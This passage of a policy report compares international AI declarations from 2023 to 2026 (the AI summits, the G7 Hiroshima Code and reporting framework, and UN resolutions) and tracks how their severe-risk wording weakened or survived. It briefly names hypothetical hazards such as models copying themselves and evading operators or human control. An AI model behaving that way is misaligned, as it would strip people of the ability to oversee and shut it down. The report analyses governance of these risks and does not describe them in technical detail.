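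The score overstates how firmly the ministers committed themselves. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks". But in the statement, the ministers used "recognize", "acknowledge" and "plan" when they wrote about safety. They used "we are committed" four times, always about innovation or inclusivity. The paragraph on managing frontier risks also covers only "commercially or publicly available" models, which leaves out military systems and models that companies use only internally.

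The regulatory news service MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreements. The Chinese company Zhipu.ai did join the separate company pledge.

### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the pledge, lists the first 16 companies. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit. The steps were roughly these:

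1. Assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and check how close the model is to them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risks below the thresholds.
4. If no safeguard can do so, decline "to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The last step is a stronger promise than governments made in any of the declarations. But each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government and others "as appropriate", and could withhold commercially sensitive details. The ministers' thresholds would have given outsiders a common standard for comparing the companies. The two Seoul promises therefore depended on each other, and both were due at the Paris summit.

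### How Paris lost the follow-up

French organisers at first planned for some continuity. Hersey (2024), in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit*, described a draft closing statement from December 2024 that included plans for a new global forum on AI governance, to which the network of safety institutes would have contributed.

An early draft also provided for checks on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. According to Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, participants would have "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved on the voluntary commitments". In the final statement, they wrote only "we note the voluntary commitments launched there" and left out the work of the safety institutes. The change to the weaker verb "note" removed the only proposed means of checking whether the companies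 had kept their word.

Negotiators had made this change before leaders arrived, so last-minute bargaining at the summit cannot explain it. The draft of 30 January 2025, which the news site Transformer published in full in *Leaked*, already has the weaker sentence. EU governments approved the text on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). None of these documents shows who asked for the change.

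The final Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) uses the word "risks" once, about "information integrity" (the spread of false or misleading content), while the Bletchley Declaration uses "risk" or "risks" 18 times. The Paris signatories called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", which gives CONTENT 1. They also praised the earlier summits and noted the commitments, which gives COMMITMENT 1. Their promise to "keep addressing" false content does not raise the score because it names no new action and has little to do with severe risk.

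The Paris Statement does not mention the thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries had planned to propose them by the summit, and 21 of those countries signed the statement without explaining what had happened to the plan. A footnote in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated three days before the summit, also limited the text to civil uses of AI and described this as the practice of earlier summits.

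The US and the UK refused to sign despite the cautious wording. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank on European policy, they cited the threat to innovation and too little attention to security.

### New Delhi without "risk" or "safety"

CEPA also found that the New Delhi Declaration "does not use 'risk' or 'safety' at all", and the text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), confirms this. The declaration does not use the words "safe", "harm" or "frontier" either, and it does not refer to Bletchley, Seoul or the company commitments of 2024.

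The nearest passage is a paragraph headed "Secure and Trusted AI", in which governments state that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". This closely resembles a sentence from Bletchley, where they called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of actions to address them, "especially urgent". If the drafters reused that sentence, they changed "risks" to "security aspects" and "especially urgent" to "important", and left out the actions. The sentence may have been easy to carry over because governments had already agreed to it, but its meaning changed.

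The rest of the paragraph recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, suitable policies and a "Trusted AI Commons", which is a voluntary collection of tools, tests and good practice. These general words and acts of recognition score 1 and 1, the same as Paris. The scale is too coarse to show that "safety" and the link to earlier summits have disappeared.

Drafts from the last ten days show no weakening of the language on risk. The "revised" draft that EU governments received on 10 February 2026, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already lacked both words. The version that the Council sent them for endorsement three days later has the same security paragraph as the final text. An earlier draft must have existed, since this one was a revision, but these copies do not show whether it mentioned risk. With the wording already settled, India delayed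 publication by a day to gain more signatories, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

### More subjects and more signatories

From Bletchley to New Delhi, breadth rose from four subjects to seven while CONTENT fell from 3 to 1, as critics of broad agendas predict. All the Bletchley governments except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text, so the loss of original signatories cannot explain its weaker wording.

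The Seoul Ministerial Statement does not fit the idea that a broad agenda crowds out severe risk. It covers eight subjects, more than any other declaration in the series, and also has the highest scores. Its breadth depends on how finely the text is divided, since its headings cover only three subjects: safety, innovation and inclusivity. But the ministers, including those from India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, gave six paragraphs to safety and seven to innovation and inclusivity, and still agreed on the most specific severe-risk wording of any summit. A broad text can evidently contain a strong severe-risk provision, at least when China is not a party.

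The later texts also promised little on the other subjects. Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported that negotiators had also scaled back plans on human rights, job protection and the environment. In New Delhi, governments used the word "voluntary" ten times and "take note of" six times, mostly about development and skills. Even on access to computing power, the subject of most interest to many newcomers, they only took note of a voluntary charter. If governments had made concessions on the added subjects at the expense of severe risk, one would expect firmer promises on those subjects. The drafts are more consistent with a general reluctance among governments to promise anything.

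Seoul gives some support to the case for broad agendas, but the later summits do not. The drafts of 30 January and 7 February 2025 do not mention the thresholds, so any government that tried to keep them in had failed by then. New Delhi cannot show whether a large coalition would protect a severe-risk provision, because the text no longer had one. The declaration also contained no fund or other firm benefit that governments could have exchanged for such a provision.

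### What outlived the wording

The summits also produced a scientific report, a network of institutes and the company frameworks. All three dealt with severe risk and continued after the declarations stopped naming it, though in different conditions.

The International AI Safety Report is the most durable product of the Bletchley summit. Governments there mandated the series, which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). An interim version appeared at Seoul, and the first full edition came out just before the Paris summit. MLex counted 96 scientists behind that edition. The second edition, published two weeks before the New Delhi summit with contributions from more than 100 experts, found that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially. Neither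 the Paris nor the New Delhi text mentions the report.

The International AI Safety Report avoids the main difficulty of a consensus text, because a reluctant government cannot veto a sentence on loss of control. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, but the experts have full discretion over the content. The UK government commissioned the 2026 edition and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The contributor list in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows that China nominated a panel member. The United States backed the previous edition but declined to back this one, which went ahead anyway. The drawback of this independence is that the report commits nobody to anything, and it does not endorse any particular policy.

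The leaders' annex at Seoul led the safety institutes to begin working together. In November 2024, bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Commission met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding statement, in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), cites the annex as its basis. Kenya had not signed the leaders' declaration, so the network extended slightly beyond the declaration's original signatories.

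After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name dropped the word "safety", which MLex highlighted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The name now refers to testing but doesn't specify which dangers the members will test for. They could still study biological weapons and loss of control, but they could also spend their time testing how well a model translates.

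The network's practical work continued. Members made the UK its coordinator at the same time, and have since met in Seoul and issued guidance on good testing practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The network, which had staff and a coordinator, survived the change of vocabulary, while the thresholds, which ministers had left to future proposals, dropped out of the declarations after one summit. This supports the view that durability comes more from standing arrangements than from repeated phrases. It gives weaker support to the case for broad bargains, because ten members already interested in testing set up the network.

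The company frameworks are harder to judge. Some companies had published one before Seoul, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined the pledge by February 2025. But a published framework may be inadequate, and no government was responsible for comparing the frameworks.

Paris would have been the obvious place to follow up on the companies' commitments. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, complained that the official programme excluded follow-up from the companies. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* described organisations hastily arranging presentations on the frameworks in nearby hotels. The summit did include a panel on progress on the commitments, according to interface's *Voluntary AI Commitments at the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025).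 On the same day, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reported that speakers called the results of voluntary risk reporting patchy. A panel discussion can bring out such problems, but it does not make anyone responsible for fixing them.

### A lost purpose or a wider one?

Critics argue that the summits abandoned their original purpose. TIME recalled that they began as a place for governments to coordinate action on threats from advanced AI. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the Paris draft was a "wasted opportunity" and contained no action on AI risk. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* found no substantial safety commitments in the final text, even though the first full safety report had just appeared.

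Some of the critics were concerned about different dangers. In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote that the original vision of a safety summit had "diluted over time", but they wanted a people-centred alternative and were concerned about the AI industry's influence. Kak later told the news agency AFP that New Delhi had produced "another round of generic voluntary promises". The digital rights group Access Now, in *AI Action Summit*, objected to calls for deregulation and for "innovation at all costs". These complaints fit poorly with the idea that everyday harms had replaced severe risk on the agenda. RUSI's account of Paris also described the discussion of current harms as muted.

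The organisers saw the change as a correction. Before the Paris summit, Abhishek Singh of India and Henri Verdier of France led a seven-month working group on AI governance with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. In their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, they defended "a broad lens" covering technical standards, ethics guidelines, public policies and safety frameworks. Severe risk had less support among the organisers. Anne Bouverot, who led the Paris summit for France, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer.

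India made inclusion central to its case. Lele and Pradhan (2026), in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, emphasised that India would be the first host from the Global South, and presented the summits as moving from declarations of principle to practical results. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) observed that New Delhi was organised around the spread of AI and its benefits for development instead of safety. eTrade for all had already called Paris a success for rebalancing a debate that had concentrated on extreme risks.

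The organisers widened participation, with three African countries signing at Bletchley, seven at Paris and twelve at New Delhi. This helps explain why the hosts added subjects, but it is a weaker explanation for why severe risk disappeared. The Bletchley declaration had covered both capacity-building and catastrophic harm, and ministers from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had accepted a text on both at Seoul.

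## Did the G7's Hiroshima texts keep their severe-risk provisions?

The G7 kept its severe-risk provisions in a code for AI developers and added a procedure for reporting on it. Its leaders welcomed the code in 2023 but did not mention it in 2026. The G7 is a useful comparison with the summits because it is small, its members have fairly similar interests, and China is not a member. It also has a process devoted to advanced AI, the Hiroshima AI Process, which leaders launched at their 2023 summit in Japan. If severe risk disappears from agreed texts only when a large, varied group negotiates over many subjects, it should have remained in the G7's texts.

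| Text | Issued by | CONTENT | COMMITMENT | Mentions the Hiroshima process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding Principles (October 2023) | G7, welcomed by leaders | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Code of Conduct (October 2023) | G7, welcomed by leaders | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Apulia communiqué (June 2024) | Leaders | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Kananaskis statement on AI (June 2025) | Leaders | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Paris declaration (May 2026) | Digital ministers | 3 | 2 | Yes |
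| Évian growth statement (June 2026) | Leaders | 1 | 3 | No |
| Statement on frontier AI (October 2026) | French chair of a ministers' meeting | 3 | 1 | Yes |

The scores for Apulia and Kananaskis are based on two accounts of those texts. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises mostly rich countries on economic policy, published *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, published *Hiroshima AI Process*.

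### Eleven actions for developers

On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders welcomed two voluntary documents, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Both have the same eleven headings, each an action for developers. Under the Principles, which are worded in general terms, developers should test their systems so that they "do not pose unreasonable risks", and should not build AI that would "facilitate terrorism".

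The Code is longer and more specific. Under its first action, on finding and reducing risks, developers "commit to devote attention" to a list of hazards "as appropriate":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, such as AI that makes weapons easier for non-state groups to develop
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- dangers to health and safety, including AI that controls physical systems or interferes with critical infrastructure
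- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy
- threats to democracy and human rights, including disinformation
- an event that sets off a chain reaction and harms up to an entire city

The Code does not use the phrase "loss of control", but its item on self-copying comes closest, since people may be unable to shut down a model that has spread to other computers. The weapons item alone is enough for a CONTENT score of 3.

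Under the Code, developers should have their own staff and outside experts test a system at several points, above all before release. After release, they should watch for misuse. They should also publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model, protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft, and share information about dangerous capabilities with other developers and public authorities. But the Code sets no threshold at which a developer must stop. It calls systems that pose "substantial risks" unacceptable but doesn't explain how to recognise such a system. The companies at Seoul later promised to set their own thresholds.

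The remaining actions cover subjects such as labelling AI-generated content, technical standards, and personal data and copyright. Action 9 asks developers to prioritise AI that helps with the climate crisis, global health and education. Grouped by subject, the eleven actions give both documents a breadth of about seven. The same governments issued both documents at the same time and with the same breadth, so breadth cannot explain why only one of them mentions biological weapons. The more likely reason is that the Principles set out a general position while the Code gives developers instructions, and an instruction to test is of little use unless it specifies what to test for. Specific wording is also easier for governments to accept when the duties fall on companies.

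The broader items do not seem to have weakened the hazard list. Developers "commit" to attend to the hazards, but they only "should" support digital literacy and are only "encouraged" to contribute to standards. This is the reverse of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, where ministers used "committed" only for innovation and inclusivity. Severe risk is less prominent in Action 8, on research, whose long list of examples includes democratic values, children, copyright and the environment but leaves out weapons and self-copying models.

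In December 2023, digital ministers endorsed a larger framework that included both documents. Habuka and Socol de la Osa called it "a promising signal of international alignment" in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The governments mainly promised to develop proposals for monitoring whether organisations followed the Code. That is a named action, but they had not yet assigned anyone to carry it out, so COMMITMENT is 2.

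### The reporting framework

Italy made the Code's use a priority of its 2024 presidency, and G7 officials asked the OECD to design the monitoring, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Twenty organisations from ten countries tried out the system that summer, and it opened in February 2025. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes a simple procedure:

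1. An organisation decides whether to take part. Developers, deployers and providers of advanced AI may all do so.
2. It answers structured questions on the Code's eleven actions, in areas such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing.
3. The OECD publishes the answers online.
4. The organisation can update its report every year, and the OECD analyses the reports as a group.

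The Code has no separate action on severe risk, so a developer would describe its tests for biological weapons risks or self-copying mainly in its answers on risk assessment, alongside its work on bias and privacy.

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, and the total had reached 25 by May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the early reporters. CAIDP's list of early reporters also includes a preparatory school, but not Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

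The OECD analysed 20 of these reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?* and summarised the results in *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Organisations with highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms focused more on systemic risks and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. A few organisations were looking into security problems that might come with artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In a press release on the same analysis, the OECD (2025) said many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" for assessing and reducing risks.

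These findings are better evidence of what companies do than of the Code's influence. The Code does not call for capability thresholds, so developers probably adopted them for other reasons, such as the Seoul pledge. Several participants did tell the OECD that preparing a report had clarified responsibilities within their organisation, which is a modest benefit.

The reports are also hard to compare. The framework defines "advanced AI" so broadly that small teams adapting regional language models answered the same questions as frontier developers. Participants strongly opposed any ranking because it could punish those who report honestly and discourage others from reporting. The argument is reasonable, since a company can avoid a bad rank by not reporting. Without some comparison, though, a reader can learn that two developers have thresholds for biological weapons but can't easily tell which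 is stricter.

### What changed in May 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, the day before a meeting of G7 digital ministers. In a press release, the OECD (2026) said it aimed to extend the framework "beyond large model developers" and make reporting easier for small and medium-sized firms. Under the main changes listed on the OECD's policy website (OECD, 2026), model developers, application developers and deployers can each concentrate on the questions that suit their role. The new version also covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and links to a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

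More than 50 organisations promised to report under version 2.0, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, the online retailer Zalando and the Paris transport operator RATP. Google and Anthropic had reported in the first round but were not on the list of pledges, although a company could report without one. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026), by the Japanese news editor 春夏冬, notes that 31 organisations had published answers by early October.

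As more retailers and small firms join, a smaller share of the reports will concern severe risk. This need not weaken what frontier developers report, since, as in Gilligan's model, newcomers with light duties do not reduce anyone else's duties. Separate questions for each role could even make frontier developers easier to compare. The risk is that the simplified format will leave less room for the detail that makes a report on dangerous capabilities useful. The OECD's next review, which will use reports submitted by 1 September 2026, should give a first indication.

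### From Apulia to Évian

At Apulia in June 2024, G7 leaders repeated their commitment to develop the reporting framework with the OECD, so their communiqué scores 3 on COMMITMENT. It described danger in general terms, so it scores 1 on CONTENT.

A year later at Kananaskis, under Canada's presidency, leaders issued a statement called *AI for Prosperity* and launched a roadmap for spreading the use of AI. They planned to "leverage the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) to foster trust", as quoted by CAIDP. The Code, which in 2023 was meant to make advanced AI safer, was now also a way to persuade people to adopt AI. The plan includes no particular action, so COMMITMENT falls to 1. Two weeks earlier, CAIDP had asked the leaders for something much stronger, a duty to shut down AI systems that evade human control.

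At Évian in June 2026, G7 leaders adopted nine statements on subjects from Ebola and cancer to critical minerals and drug trafficking, but none on AI as a whole. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, found that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, even though its reporting framework had been revised only weeks before.

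The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. Leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and "potential risks" of AI, including for banks, productivity and jobs. In light of recent developments in frontier models, they also asked the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing and identify best practices "as appropriate". COMMITMENT is 3 because the statement gives a named task to a named body. But the group consists of cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities. Their expertise suits protecting payment systems, and they are poorly placed to judge whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen.

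In a separate call on protecting children online, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the leaders supported "common standards" for assessing how AI models affect minors' safety. They were evidently willing to endorse model testing in writing when the subject was children.

The leaders spent time on frontier AI despite having nine other subjects to discuss. According to Tanner and colleagues, these discussions covered sharing information about incidents. At the leaders' lunch with AI executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). Leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*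 (2026).

President Emmanuel Macron called frontier models the "challenge that lies before us" and said the leaders had agreed to work on a platform where democracies could set common standards and share information on security (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). Ministers were to finalise the plan in September. The leaders therefore discussed the dangers of frontier AI and arranged further talks, but they agreed on little text about those dangers. Negotiating nine statements may have left little time for a tenth, though these accounts do not show that anyone proposed one or objected to a reference to Hiroshima.

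### What ministers wrote in the same year

Less than three weeks before Évian, the G7's digital ministers (2026) had been more explicit. They recognised that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks and for "the development of chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". They praised the revised reporting framework and promised to start discussions with the OECD, members of the network of AI safety institutes, and others on making risk assessments easier to compare. The declaration also covered AI adoption, energy and resources, and children's safety, which gives it a breadth of four.

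The ministers' text was still weaker than the Code in some respects. It left out nuclear weapons and self-copying models, and it called for a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks. In December 2025, G7 ministers in Montréal had linked the reporting framework mainly to "user trust". Their declaration was mainly about AI for growth, quantum technologies, the digital economy and supply chains (G7, 2025).

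Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* reported that American reservations during the Paris negotiations had made the declaration less ambitious on the sustainability of data centres. The declaration still included the passage on malicious use, so an objection to one paragraph does not necessarily weaken the others.

*Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on 22 September, after the summit, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken with G7 counterparts about creating an international organisation for AI safety. The digital ministers met online on 20 October, and France issued a chair's statement on frontier AI. According to 春夏冬, who worked from the Japanese government's provisional translation, the statement names two kinds of danger. One comes from cybersecurity problems and from unintended behaviour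 that could lead to loss of control. The other is misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

The statement also records a need for G7 members to share information about risks and incidents, and recommends using existing work, including the Hiroshima reporting framework. Ministers considered a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's digital, cyber, finance and foreign policy officials if a serious development in frontier AI cut across their fields. They did not decide to create it, so COMMITMENT is only 1. Issuing a chair's statement instead of a declaration may have made it easier to mention loss of control.

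These texts allow a closer comparison than the summits do, because France was the host and the G7 members were the same each time. Host and membership therefore cannot explain why CONTENT went from 3 to 1 and back to 3 between May and October 2026. The ministers' and leaders' different roles are a better explanation, because digital ministers deal with AI directly, while the leaders' paragraph on frontier AI appeared in an economic statement. Events may explain why loss of control appeared in October but not in May. In September several heads of AI companies publicly called for slower development and cited that danger, as Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, noted in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026).

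At the October meeting, Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined for the item on children's safety, while only G7 members and the OECD discussed frontier AI. With this format, France could invite more countries without asking them all to agree on severe risk.

### Adding supporters without reopening the Code

The Hiroshima process has gained supporters in a similar way. Japan launched a Friends Group for sympathetic governments in May 2024, and by August 2026 it included 69 countries and the EU, according to 春夏冬. A separate community of companies and other organisations had 52 members by October. The Code already existed when these newcomers joined, so the G7 did not have to bargain with them over biological weapons or self-copying models. This is close to the sequence Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended for treaties.

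Inertia has also helped the Code keep its hazard list, which remains unless governments reopen the text. The G7 called the Code a "living document" and promised to review it, but CAIDP's list of Hiroshima process documents contains no revised version. The reporting framework also continued while leaders didn't mention it, because the OECD ran it and companies could keep submitting reports.

Other negotiators can reuse the wording. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, who led the discussion of safe AI at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, proposed the Code as one basis for a common UN safety standard, and the Paris Call of November 2026 also cites the Hiroshima process. But this kind of support requires little of a government. A country can join the Friends Group even if none of its developers report, and as 春夏冬 pointed out, a larger group does not by itself improve the reporting. The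 number of Japanese companies that reported was still seven in October 2026, the same as in April 2025.

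## What did the UN General Assembly's AI texts keep and leave out?

The General Assembly called for safe AI in each of its four main AI texts of 2024 and 2025, but their AI provisions do not mention catastrophic harm, biological weapons or loss of control. It adopted all four without a vote. The last text created a scientific panel and an annual meeting that can take up severe risk if their members or chairs choose to.

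| Text | Who led the work | Breadth | CONTENT | COMMITMENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | United States | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Resolution 78/311 (July 2024) | China | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Global Digital Compact, AI part (September 2024) | Sweden and Zambia, as facilitators | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Resolution 79/325 (August 2025) | Costa Rica and Spain, as facilitators | 7 | 1 | 3 |

The breadth count includes subjects that appear only as a lettered item within a paragraph. Counting only numbered paragraphs would reduce the figure for resolution 78/265 from 15 to 6. On either count, CONTENT is 1 for both long and short lists of subjects.

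### An American resolution on development

The United States led resolution 78/265 on AI for sustainable development, and more than 120 other states backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. Most of the resolution's paragraphs are about access, assistance and skills for poorer countries. It also covers subjects such as human rights, data, competition, copyright, jobs and the labelling of AI-generated content.

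The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) listed 55 sponsors in its draft of 11 March 2024. Nineteen of them had accepted the word "catastrophic" four months earlier, when they endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The resolution describes lesser harms. AI without adequate safeguards could slow development, widen digital divides, reinforce bias, undermine reliable information, invade privacy and increase the "potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". That last phrase could cover a biological attack or a model that escapes human control, but it mentions neither.

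The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, used stronger language when she introduced the text, telling the Assembly that AI posed "existential, universal challenges", according to SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. But her example was deepfakes that could corrupt political debate, so she was not using "existential" to refer to severe risk.

The Assembly only encouraged governments to promote measures for finding and reducing risks before AI systems come into use. No one committed to testing anything, so COMMITMENT is 1. The Assembly also added a balancing clause in the same sentence, that the measures should "promote innovation", and stressed elsewhere that the standard of safe AI should "promote, not hinder, digital transformation".

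In its firmest wording, the Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. A lawyer could argue that this provision covers a system capable of mass killing, because such a system threatens the right to life. But the provision concerns the use of AI, and a dangerous model can do harm before anyone has decided to use it.

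### China's resolution on capacity-building

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a text proposed by China and co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The text, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), has fifteen operative paragraphs, and none is mainly about safety. In the preamble, the Assembly recognised that AI without adequate safeguards "could pose potential risks and challenges". The Chinese resolution omits the list of risks that the American one had included at this point.

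In 2024, the Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties developing countries face in AI capacity-building. Neither resolution required any reporting on AI safety.

Resolution 78/311 covers the fewest subjects of the four texts, but its wording on severe risk is no stronger than that of the longest, so a short agenda helps keep attention on severe risk only if it includes that subject.

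### What "safe, secure and trustworthy" covers

The adjectives "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" appear together in all four UN texts, the Seoul leaders' declaration and the Paris Statement. Resolution 78/265 defines AI systems with these qualities as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", respectful of human rights and international law, privacy-preserving, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible. China's resolution repeats most of this definition but drops privacy, sustainable development and responsibility. The Compact's AI part and resolution 79/325 use the three adjectives without defining them.

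An unreliable translation tool and a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen both fail the Assembly's standard for safe AI. Because the standard covers both ordinary product safety and severe risk, a government can keep its promise to promote safe AI by working only on product safety. A ministry that tests hospital software for bias meets that promise even if it never examines a frontier model.

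"Human oversight" is similarly flexible. The Compact and resolution 79/325 call for "robust human oversight", which can be read as a safeguard against loss of control. But the examples the Assembly gave in resolution 78/265 were reviews of automated decisions and a right to have a person decide instead. These measures help someone whose benefit claim a computer has rejected, but would do little about a model that evades its operators.

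### The limit to civil AI

Resolution 78/265 covers only AI systems "in the non-military domain". It therefore leaves out some of the gravest risks, including those from autonomous weapons, AI in the command of nuclear forces, and any state programme that uses AI to design weapons.

The texts' non-military scope still covers other grave cases, such as a terrorist misusing a commercial chatbot or a company losing control of its own model. The boundary is hard to draw because armies can use the same models as everyone else. In June 2025, *Final Stretch, High Stakes*, by the digital rights group Global Partners Digital, warned that the limit could exclude many "dual-use" systems, meaning those with both civil and military applications.

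Excluding military uses probably made consensus easier. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, military use of technology was one of the subjects on which states clashed before they adopted the Compact. A state that refuses to discuss its armed forces can still accept a civil text, and that text can include paragraphs on severe risks from civil AI without waiting for agreement on weapons. But the Assembly's civil texts contain no such paragraphs, so the exclusion gained nothing on severe risk.

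### Four drafts of the Compact

The Global Digital Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on UN reform that the Assembly adopted in September 2024. One of the Compact's five objectives covers AI, and the others cover digital divides, the digital economy, online safety and data. The Compact's drafts show more of the bargaining than the two resolutions do.

Early versions gave AI safety a larger place. The zero draft, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) of 1 April, would have had governments recognise "new risks for humanity, some of which are yet unknown". The drafters had removed this phrase by the first revision in May. A second revision followed in June and a third, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), in July.

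| Subject | Zero draft, 1 April | Revision 1, 15 May | Revision 2, 26 June | Revision 3, 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Reports every six months and gives "early warning" as necessary | Issues reports and contributes to "mitigation measures" | Issues annual reports and identifies knowledge gaps | Assesses impacts, risks and opportunities, with no reporting schedule |
| Meeting on AI governance | Includes experts from AI safety institutes | Brings together officials responsible for AI safety and governance | Brings together member states | Involves governments and all relevant stakeholders |
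| Common rules | Harmonised safety standards and risk management | Interoperable safety standards and risk management | As in revision 1 | Shared best practices and "common understanding" |
| Money for capacity-building | A fund with a target of $100 million | A fund with an initial $100 million | A fund with no amount | A request for "innovative financing options" |

The adopted Compact follows revision 3 on all four subjects. Governments committed to creating the panel and made risk assessment one of its tasks, but they put off deciding its terms, so COMMITMENT is 2.

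The zero draft would also have linked the UN to the AI safety summits, by having the annual meeting promote standards on civil AI safety that had come out of them. Ministers at the Seoul summit were about to set out such work in detail, and a link to it would have given delegates in New York some agreed language on severe risk. The first revision no longer mentioned the summits.

Unwillingness to promise much explains the loss of safety provisions in Revision 2 better than competition from other subjects does. The revision gives some support to the competition explanation, since human oversight and linguistic diversity gained items of their own while the panel lost its role in mitigation and the group of safety officials disappeared. But the fund also lost its $100 million. If developing countries had traded safety for capacity-building, the fund should have grown, or at least survived. Instead,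 safety and capacity-building both lost their most concrete provisions, as several subjects later did in the drafts for the Paris summit.

The drafts do not show who wanted each change. Governments had until 16 July to object to revision 3 under the silence procedure, and a commentator's blog post, *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), lists the EU, the G-77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia among those that did. Devex's *Who will control the internet* names China, Russia and the United States among the governments that rejected a draft. These objections cannot explain the cuts in the table because the drafters had already made them.

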